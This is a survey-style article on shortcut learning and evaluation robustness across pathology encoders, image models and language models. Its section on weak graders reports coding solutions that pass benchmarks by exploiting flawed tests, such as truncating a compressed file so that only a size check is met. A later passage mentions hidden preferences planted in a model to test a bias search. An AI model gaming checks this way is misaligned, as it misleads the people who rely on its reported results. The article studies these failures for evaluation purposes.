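Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue in different ways, so a slide's appearance often reveals where it came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly this affects ten encoders. They used 2,000 small image tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

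*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. A score of 1 is not reassuring in itself, because an encoder that arranged the tiles at random would also score about 1. In this dataset, two random tiles are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre (21% for each).

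The researchers then looked at actual errors, using a nearest-neighbour classifier. It gives each tile the most common label among its neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused a mistake. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied tiles. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre, and the other nine encoders showed the same tendency to varying degrees.

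Kömen and colleagues developed the index further in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains how PathoROB's robustness index sorts a tile's neighbours.

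| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same tissue class | Ignored | SO |
| Other tissue class | OS | Ignored |

The index is

RI = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS)

where the sums run over all tiles. It is 0 if the centre determines which tiles are close together and 1 if the tissue does. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has ten neighbours: six tumour tiles from A, three tumour tiles from B and one healthy tile from A. The six don't count, because either the tissue or the hospital could explain why they are close. If every tile had neighbours like these, the index would be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

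*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarised Kömen and colleagues' work before the journal version appeared, gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 encoders they tested. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Kömen and colleagues also combined stain normalisation, which makes slide colours more alike, with batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between centres. Performance still dropped across medical centres.

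Two encoders' scores on the index could describe largely different tiles, which weakens comparisons between them. The benchmark's procedure led Grisi and colleagues to use 11 neighbours per tile on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from two centres. The nearest neighbour of either informative type typically ranked about 149th, so most tiles contributed nothing. The share that did contribute ranged from 10% to 46% depending on the encoder.

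Their alternative gives every tile a score:

margin = (*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)) / (*d*(OS) + *d*(SO))

where each *d* is the average distance to the five nearest neighbours of that type. A positive margin means that the tile is closer to the same tissue from another centre than to different tissue from its own. The median margin ranged from −0.44 for an encoder called Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. CONCH and Hibou-L identified tumours equally well on Camelyon, with 97% accuracy, so an ordinary test would not have separated them. Even for Virchow2, the margin was zero or negative for 13% of tiles.

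DINOv2, a network trained on everyday photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. It was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours, but it also encoded the centre least. Many of the pathology encoders seem to have learned features of the laboratory as well as the tissue from their training slides.

### From susceptibility to lost accuracy

To find out whether these scores predict actual shortcuts, Grisi and colleagues repeated another test from PathoROB:

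1. Freeze the encoder.
2. Build a series of training sets in which the link between centre and tissue class gets steadily stronger, while the number of tiles from each centre and class stays the same.
3. Train a linear classifier on each set.
4. Test every classifier on tiles in which centre and class are unrelated.

They measured the link with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 if two variables are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the tag example, where the tag agrees with the disease in 90% of images, *V* is 0.8. The loss at each step is

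*g*(*V*) = (*a*(*V*) − *a*(0)) / (*a*(0) − chance)

where *a* is the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the classes. Like the corrected ratio for benchmarks without images, this formula counts only accuracy above chance.

Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. The simpler robustness index predicted the losses about as well. At centres that had supplied no training data, the correlations for the margin fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, probably because other differences between centres also affected accuracy there.

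This is good evidence that an evaluator can rank encoders by susceptibility in advance, although two of the three comparisons used the same tiles to calculate the margin and to test the classifiers. The ranking doesn't determine how well an encoder will perform in a particular use. In a smaller comparison of four encoders for whole slides, MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin but lost the least accuracy when the researchers tested it at the training centres. If a laboratory finds no link between centre and diagnosis in its data, even a susceptible encoder may cause little trouble.

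*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* shows how much depends on the data used after pretraining. Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen encoders to label breast X-rays as healthy, benign or malignant. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

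| Encoder | Trained on one dataset, tested on the same one | Trained on one dataset, tested on others | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MammoCLIP (mammograms) | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| DINOv2 (everyday photographs) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

MammoCLIP's advantage disappeared when the classifiers were tested on another dataset. Its embeddings also clustered clearly by dataset, so a classifier could easily have used the dataset as a shortcut. But the mix of diagnoses differed between datasets, and one had no benign cases, so shortcuts may explain only part of the drop. The results in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because those classifiers had trained on images from every dataset in the test.

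### Correcting the encoder

If an encoder is susceptible, its developers can train it further so that it represents the same tissue more similarly across laboratories. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, did this with ten encoders and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81. Its embeddings of Camelyon tiles had clustered by centre, but after the extra training they clustered by whether the tissue was cancerous, even though that training included none of the Camelyon centres. The original Phikon improved much less on Camelyon, from 0.01 to 0.24.

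*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), by researchers at the company Waiv, reports a higher index for every encoder it tested, with gains of 0.05 to 0.37 and scores converging towards about 0.9. It also reports no trade-off with general performance. That holds on average, but one encoder did worse on one of the three performance benchmarks and another did very slightly worse on a different one.

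All these measurements need a label for the confound. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot identify a confound that nobody has specified. The medical centre is a useful label because it covers staining, scanning and tissue preparation, so an evaluator doesn't have to know which of them matters. But it will not reveal a cue that varies within a centre, such as one technician's habit of marking suspicious slides.

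### One encoder, several tasks

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in encoders without specifying a confound first. One encoder was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. The researchers used its embeddings to train a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from two sources. The NIH images were all negative, while a GitHub collection had both positive and negative cases.

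The classifier's average accuracy across the two classes was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but mislabeled 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive. The test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the problem was more serious than the overall false-positive rate of 14% suggested.

Stratifying by source would reveal this, if the evaluator knew the source of each image. Kauffmann and colleagues also used a method called BiLRP, which needs neither the source nor a task. It explains why an encoder gives two images similar embeddings. The similarity is

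*y* = Σₖ Φₖ(*x*) Φₖ(*x*′)

where Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*th number in the embedding of image *x*. For each *k*, BiLRP makes a heat map of both images and combines them, then adds up the results. The output shows which pairs of regions, one from each image, account for the similarity. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, they were written annotations on the films.

The original CLIP also responded to writing. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and BiLRP traced the similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks to a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every test picture lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. An encoder's sensitivity to writing can therefore affect tasks as different as diagnosing COVID-19 and recognising trucks. CLIP probably learned to use writing because it often helps to match a picture with its caption.

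Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were unaffected by the logo but responded to people. They learn by matching differently cropped copies of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match the copies. In a task with 16 kinds of fish, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6% when the researchers kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes.

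Correcting the encoder can help every classifier built on it. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text, the truck classifier scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the logo. The same change would probably harm a system for reading road signs, which needs to recognize text.

Some of the cues they found would be hard for a person to see. PatchCore, a system that uses a pretrained network to find manufacturing defects, had an F1 score of 0.92. The score fell to 0.85 when the researchers shrank the photographs with better software, which smoothed away very fine pixel patterns. Slightly blurring the input raised the score to 0.97 with the old software and 0.96 with the new.

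### The watermark on the cartons

A shortcut can go unnoticed for years in a dataset that thousands of researchers use. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the test pictures do. A standard network, ResNet-50, recognised only 48% of the cartons in the test set, compared with 76% accuracy overall. Heat maps highlighted the watermark in training pictures.

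The researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture and ran a wide range of models on them. Accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a mark across an object should make it harder to recognise. Accuracy over all classes fell by 10.7 points on average and by 26.7 points for ResNet-50, but that is a less specific measure of the shortcut. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of its fall in accuracy probably has another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object.

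Versions of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet's labels also gained 12 to 16 percentage points on cartons, though this is only six to eight pictures because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. It is still plausible that these models learned to associate watermarks with cartons, since Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some of them. A larger dataset can contain the same correlation as ImageNet when both are collected from the web.

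They also found that reducing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. They made artificial pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost when one of these cues was misleading, both with ordinary training and with group DRO, a method that concentrates on the groups where a model does worst. They gave group DRO labels for only one of the cues.

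| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 |

Group DRO reduced the loss from the labelled cue, almost to zero when the object was labelled, but more than doubled the loss from the unlabelled cue. This makes sense because the unlabelled cue still helped to predict the answer in the training data. The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. For example, training on pictures with altered textures raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but this was a difference of only three pictures.

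Larger pretraining sets did not reliably solve the problem either. SWAG, an encoder trained on 3.6 billion images, performed much better than a comparable ImageNet model on drawings and other unusual renderings of objects. But when a simple classifier used SWAG's frozen embeddings, misleading backgrounds lowered its score by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet model. An evaluator who retests only the corrected cue could miss a new problem of this kind, so repeating every available test after a correction is worthwhile.

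### Testing the encoder in use

Once someone has chosen a task, an evaluator can stratify the results. Raythatha, Ye and colleagues did this in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) for bowel injuries in CT scans of trauma patients. Only 2.3% of the patients in their training data had a bowel injury, so a model might raise too many false alarms because its threshold is wrong for such a rare condition. It might also mistake other injuries, such as a torn liver, for bowel injuries.

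To separate these explanations, the researchers compared specificity in two groups of patients without bowel injuries. The 50 patients in one group had no abdominal disease or injury, and the 58 in the other had an injured liver, spleen or kidney. Prevalence was zero in both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them. If the threshold were simply too low, false alarms should be common in both.

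| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity, healthy abdomen | Specificity, other organ injured | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, no training on the task | 90.5% | 84.0% | 32.8% | 0.64 |
| RadDINO with a linear classifier | 78.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.68 |
| Task-specific convolutional network | 73.8% | 96.0% | 55.2% | 0.64 |
| Task-specific transformer | 42.9% | 100% | 75.9% | 0.58 |
| Task-specific ensemble | 40.5% | 100% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

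All five models raised more false alarms when another organ was injured. MedCLIP gives the cleanest evidence because it had not trained on the scans of the 50 patients with healthy abdomens. The researchers took those scans from the training data, so the other four models may have trained on them. MedCLIP's specificity still fell by 51 points, which strongly suggests that it confuses bowel injuries with other injuries. It may respond to general signs of damage, such as free fluid, that are relevant to a bowel injury but not specific to it.

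Raythatha and colleagues also conclude that the two foundation models are more prone to this confusion than the task-specific ones, because their specificity fell by 50 to 51 points compared with 12 to 41. The table does not support that comparison well. The ensemble raised fewer false alarms partly because it flagged fewer patients overall, and it missed about 60% of the bowel injuries. Comparing specificity at the same sensitivity would be fairer. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, and it measures how well each model distinguishes bowel injuries from other organ injuries, because every patient without a bowel injury in the main test set had another organ injury. The foundation models' AUCs were at least as high as the others'. All five models had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68, so none would distinguish these injuries well at any threshold.

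## Language models and multimodal assistants

Users of a language model describe the task in a prompt, the text to which the model replies. Multimodal assistants also accept images. Anyone who builds on a pretrained image encoder must first choose a task and collect labelled examples, which gives an evaluator something to test. With a language model, each prompt can introduce a new task and new confounds.

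### Why the methods need adapting

For an X-ray model, an evaluator can start by tabulating the recorded variables against the diagnosis. But developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so outside evaluators can't see which cues accompanied the right answers or whether the data included a test question. They have to look for possible shortcuts in the prompts, including wording, format, language, length, the position of the right answer among the options, what users reveal about themselves, and whether the prompt looks like a test.

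Many tasks are also open-ended. An X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, but there are many acceptable ways to summarise a report or repair a program. A person, a set of automatic checks or another model has to grade the result, and any of them can be wrong.

People disagree about how to rank values such as privacy and truthfulness. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 language models rank such values in abstract questions and in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to pick one of two values in both settings, the rank correlation for LLaMA-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "depends" or "equal preference". When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few decisive choices remained. An evaluator who forces a choice may therefore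 be measuring the effect of the answer format.

Language models have two advantages for an evaluator. Text is much easier to edit precisely than an X-ray, and most models can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, because they choose each word partly at random.

### A procedure for prompts

1. Record the properties of each prompt and its context, such as length, language, layout, option order and any details about the user.
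2. Stratify the results by each property.
3. For any property that looks suspicious, write pairs of prompts that differ only in that property and have the same correct answer.
4. Collect several answers to each version, and run the unchanged prompt a second time as a control.
5. Repeat the comparison on new questions, new layouts and, if possible, a different task.

The records should also cover how the test was run. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends publishing the exact prompt template, the sampling settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the method for combining results.

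As with images, stratification can only suggest a shortcut, because the groups being compared may also differ in difficulty. Long questions, for example, are often harder than short ones. Paired prompts control for this difference because both versions contain the same question.

The last step matters because an effect may depend on the layout in which it was found. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined rewrites that made a model fail questions it had answered correctly in all four option orders. Of the 32 such rewrites, 28 caused a failure in exactly one order, and none did so in all four. An evaluator who tested only one order would have blamed the wording alone for failures that also depended on the order.

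### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model eight multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, with the right answer always listed first. The evaluator then repeats the prompts in two separate tests, one that moves the right answer to the last position and one that adds an irrelevant sentence about the weather. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Correct answers out of 20 | Original | Same prompt again | Right answer moved last | Weather sentence added |
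|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Question 2 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 19 |
| Question 3 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Question 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Question 5 | 15 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Question 6 | 17 | 15 | 16 | 11 |
| Question 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Question 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Mean absolute change per question | | 9 points | 18 points | 26 points |

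In the control, where nothing had changed, sampling noise alone shifted results on individual questions by up to three answers, and the mean absolute change was 9 percentage points.

Moving the right answer lowered the score on all eight questions, though by only one answer on questions 3 and 6. The average fall was 17.5 points. To see whether chance could explain it, the evaluator calculates a 95% interval by dividing the standard deviation of the eight changes (11.3 points) by √8 and multiplying by 2.36, the factor for eight questions. The margin is 9.5 points, so the interval for the average fall runs from 8 to 27 points. The effect is systematic, and a preference for the first option would explain it.

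The weather sentence did not change average accuracy, but it changed accuracy on individual questions three times as much as the control did. The model is unstable, though the changes had no consistent direction. Because they varied so much, the average change of zero has a margin of error of 27 points, and eight questions are far too few to rule out a systematic effect.

Repeated sampling is what makes these distinctions possible. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, two single answers to the same prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

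Var(*A*) = Varₓ(E[*A* | *x*]) + Eₓ(Var[*A* | *x*])

Here *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *x* is the question. The first term reflects differences between questions, which only more questions can average out. The second reflects variation among answers to the same question, and collecting *K* answers per question divides it by *K*.

Pairing helps with the first term, since a hard question is usually hard in both versions. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies to two versions of a prompt.

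### Irrelevant text, typos and formats

Early language models could be very sensitive to format. *EvalSafetyGap* recounts that small formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

Current models look much steadier on average, but the average can mislead. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings in front of benchmark questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without the strings and 20 with them, two for each of ten different meaningless texts. They measured instability as the mean absolute change in accuracy per question.

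They also measured the average fall among the worst-affected 10% of questions. Random variation would put both figures above zero even if the strings had no effect, so the researchers estimated its contribution by resampling the original answers and subtracted it. The table shows results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average change | Mean absolute change | Fall in the worst 10% |
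|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Overall accuracy barely changed for most models, but some questions became much harder and others easier. These changes were almost uncorrelated between models, so an evaluator can't list the fragile questions in advance and reuse the list for other models. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy on that question would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

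These results are more like those from the weather sentence than those from moving the answer to last place, because a shortcut links a cue to a particular answer and random letters have no such link. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and found that longer reasoning partly reduced the instability.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of edits on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of edits, they report the largest fall, averaged over the benchmarks.

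| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The figures overstate the effect of a typical edit, since each is the worst result in its group. The researchers ran each version only once and acknowledge that they can't separate the edits' effect from sampling noise. Some of the drops are probably real, because the edits almost never removed information needed for the answer (a model judged 99.8% of the samples sound, and experts checked the riskiest edits). But a model that misreads a misspelt word has not necessarily learned a shortcut. A single type of edit changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases, so a small lead on a leaderboard may depend on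 how the prompts are laid out.

### Answer order and worked examples

Position is a better candidate for a true shortcut, because a model can learn that some answer positions are correct more often than others. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a clear case in a medical language model. The model correctly answered "B", then answered "B" again after the researchers shuffled the options, although B now had different text.

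*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, ran most of its multiple-choice tests once with the answer options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. Shuffling sometimes affected even the strongest models, and it usually affected smaller ones more. Grok 4's scores varied a lot on one small dataset, so the researchers ran more tests with the order unchanged to check how much the scores varied without shuffling.

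Gu and colleagues tested multimodal assistants on 175 medical questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. With the images withheld, shuffling the answer options lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for GPT-5, 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3 for o3. They suggest that the models had learned associations with answer positions. That is plausible, but each drop is a net change of only 7 to 11 questions, which sampling noise could largely explain.

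Worked examples in the prompt can lower accuracy more than shuffling does. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The model was right on 143 of 154 clauses (92.9%) without worked examples, but on only 83 (53.9%) with a few in the prompt. An evaluator who had used only the prompt with examples would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task.

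That result shows that format has a large effect but does not identify the cue. The study of the medical model comes closer to identifying one. Solved examples lowered the model's accuracy by 11.9 points and raised a measure of the mismatch between its mix of answer letters and the true mix from 0.137 to 0.472. The examples had evidently shifted the model towards particular letters, which an evaluator can test directly by reordering the options.

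### Finding slices in text

Slice discovery works on text as well as images. Text embeddings group prompts by topic and style, and a person then has to decide which errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues tried to reduce that work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025). Their method trains a small classifier on a few comments that a person has marked as inside or outside a slice. It then selects the comment with the least certain prediction, the person labels it, and the cycle repeats.

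They tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using internal representations from Llama 3.1 8B. A small neural network identified the slice of comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier using sparse-autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, or 8%. Labelling comments with uncertain predictions worked better than labelling comments chosen at random.

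The number of labels needed depended heavily on the slice. A few hundred were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, which can be recognized by particular words. For "disagree" and "sad", the simpler classifier hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

All of these slices already had names and labels, so the experiment measured how little effort a person needs to mark out a known group. The method would help an evaluator who has noticed three odd errors and wants to find the rest. The experiment doesn't show that the method would help anyone find a group they had not suspected.

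When a language model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, the prompt contains only part of the relevant information. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups coding tasks by measures taken from the agent's logs. One is how far the agent moves between stages of the work, such as exploring the code, editing it and testing the result. Another is the share of files changed in the known correct solution that the agent also changed.

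Their search favours slices in which the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so the search itself creates part of any large gap between slices, as with the slices that Domino found in medical images. If the agent kept switching between editing and testing on a slice of tasks, we can tell that it had difficulty, but not which feature of the tasks caused the difficulty. The method is meant for choosing what to retest after a developer changes the system, rather than for detecting shortcuts.

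### Automated search for hypotheses

A language model can also suggest the cues. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated every step from hypothesis to test. They applied the method to seven models that decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students.

1. Sort the applications into ten groups by similarity and take three from each.
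2. Have a language model read these 30 applications and list attributes that might affect a decision. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
3. For each attribute, have a language model write two versions of an application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Another model discards attributes whose edits change something else as well.
4. Collect one decision on each version, and count the pairs in which the decisions differ.
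5. Check whether the tested model's written reasoning gives the attribute as a reason.

The fourth step uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs where only the first version succeeded with the number where only the second did. Sampling noise alone flips decisions equally often in both directions, so the method needs only one answer per version if it has enough applications. It used 766 to 2,500 applications per attribute, with a Bonferroni correction. But effects in opposite directions cancel out, as they did with the weather sentence.

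In one case, the researchers varied a sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, so about 93 more decisions changed in their favour than against them. Most effects in the hiring task were between 3 and 5 points. The search found effects of gender and race that other researchers had found by hand, as well as some effects they had not tested. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, and one model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't list Spanish as a requirement.

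To measure how often the search misses a preference, Arcuschin and colleagues planted preferences in a model through hidden instructions. The search found 34 of the 40 preferences that the model had been told to keep out of its reasoning, and it got the direction right each time. This is good evidence that the search works for the attributes it tests, but individual results need caution, because a third of the effects it reported have 95% intervals that include zero, and the direction of an effect may partly reflect other features of the applications. Confirming an effect on new applications, with the attribute expressed differently, would remove much of this doubt.

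Language also affected the results. When the researchers adapted an earlier study of GPT-3.5, they found six significant effects in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. Findings from English-only tests may therefore not apply to other languages.

### Shared blind spots

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the search can't test an attribute that no model proposes. Language models are likely to suggest attributes that people write about, such as gender, religion or tone, but less likely to suggest the format of a date or an extra line break.

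The risk is greater when the proposer resembles the tested model. Suppose both associate formal writing with reliability. The proposer may never list formality as an irrelevant cue. When asked to make an applicant look more reliable, it may also make the writing more formal, and a judge from the same family may approve the edit. The evaluation would then attribute the effect of formality to reliability.

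*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports a related problem with paraphrases. Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the test questions and was also one of the systems tested. On the reworded questions, both it and GPT-5.5 outscored the researchers' own system, which changed the ranking. The researchers kept this result separate from their main comparison because a model may do better on questions written in its own style. Paraphrasing had very little effect on most models in *Brittlebench*, which may have a similar cause, since GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases and may have made the questions more uniform.

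Using a proposer from another model family helps, and so do suggestions from people who know the task. Results can also guide the search, instead of a model's idea of what is plausible. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that had no apparent connection to the task but changed a model's answers. A language model wrote 24 candidates on topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any with words related to the task. The researchers kept the five that changed the results most, had the model write 24 variations, and repeated this for three rounds before testing the top candidate on new questions.

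For Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompts and 68.0% for a method that tailors prompts to each task. For three smaller models, the unrelated prompts did about as well as the best alternative. Other searches found prompts that made models choose the first option more often than they did when directly told to.

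The word "unrelated" applies only loosely to that last case, because the researchers had asked for prompts about being first. The gains in accuracy may also have an ordinary explanation. With a standard instruction to reason step by step, the 27B model solved only 33% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, which seems low for a model that scored 96% on a science quiz. An unrelated prompt may have helped it finish within a length limit or state its answer in a form the software could read. Even so, the search found prompts that nobody would have listed as hypotheses. Researchers still have to remove one element of a winning prompt at a time to work out which part matters.

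### Stated reasons as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out a cue that affected the decision. In the loan example, Arcuschin and colleagues checked the pairs of applications where the decision changed with the sentence about religion. The reasoning cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of them. In one pair, the financial details were identical, but the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

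Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own. A reader has to compare the two to see that the debts can't have caused the difference, because they were the same in both versions.

Mentioning a cue is also poor evidence that a model relies on it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Grok often added that such details were irrelevant to the loan. These comments don't establish whether the details affected its decisions.

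The study looks for influences that go unmentioned, so its filter drops any attribute that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the relevant cases, even if the reasoning cites it only to say it is "not a factor". The filter would therefore miss a model that often dismisses religion and then changes its decision because of it. When looking for shortcuts, it makes more sense to keep every attribute that changes the decisions and record separately what the reasoning contains, because an irrelevant cue is still a shortcut when the model admits to using it.

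The detector is another source of error. It agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 examples and tended to find mentions that they did not. Evaluators can still use a model's reasoning to identify possible shortcuts. If a model keeps commenting on applicants' names, an evaluator has a good reason to write paired prompts with different names.

### Weak graders

Up to this point, a wrong answer has counted against the model. But a benchmark can also be wrong, and its flaws can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks or to use a shortcut it doesn't.

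In coding benchmarks, a solution passes if it satisfies a fixed set of automatic tests. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 4,487 passing solutions by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each solution, an agent based on GPT-5.5 listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the solution might violate, and wrote new tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent then checked that the task description required the behaviour being tested.

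| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Share that failed a new test | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 rejected solutions, so the overall rejection rate of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. The rate also depends on how the audit is done. A less intensive version, which reuses each new test on every solution to the same task, rejected 1,863 solutions on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had rejected only 49% of those. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague task descriptions.

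The new tests are stronger evidence than a model's opinion because anyone can run them. But some of the solutions GPT-5.5 audited were its own, and it may overlook the same requirements when reviewing code as when writing it, so the true share of faulty solutions could be higher.

A solution can be rejected without having taken a shortcut. One solution failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse, a case that its author had overlooked and the original tests did not cover. Another, which had to produce a smaller compressed file, cut the end off a valid one. This made the file unusable, but it passed because the original test checked only the size. The benchmark was flawed in both cases, but only the second solution exploited the flaw. Yao and colleagues count the two together, so their figures measure how much the graders miss rather than how often models take shortcuts.

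Graders can also reject correct answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks with five ways of specifying the output format. Much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the software could extract an answer. For example, a model may choose correctly but be marked wrong because it writes "the second option" where the software expects "B". Evaluators should therefore count unreadable answers separately and have a person check a sample of them before concluding that a format harms the model.

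### Leaked answers and revealing options

A model may also do well because it has already seen the answer. *TESTJACK* reports that one agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% when an earlier manual review of SWE-bench excluded solutions that had passed because of weak tests or leaked answers. The drop combines both causes, so it gives no separate estimate for leakage, and the result is from an early agent.

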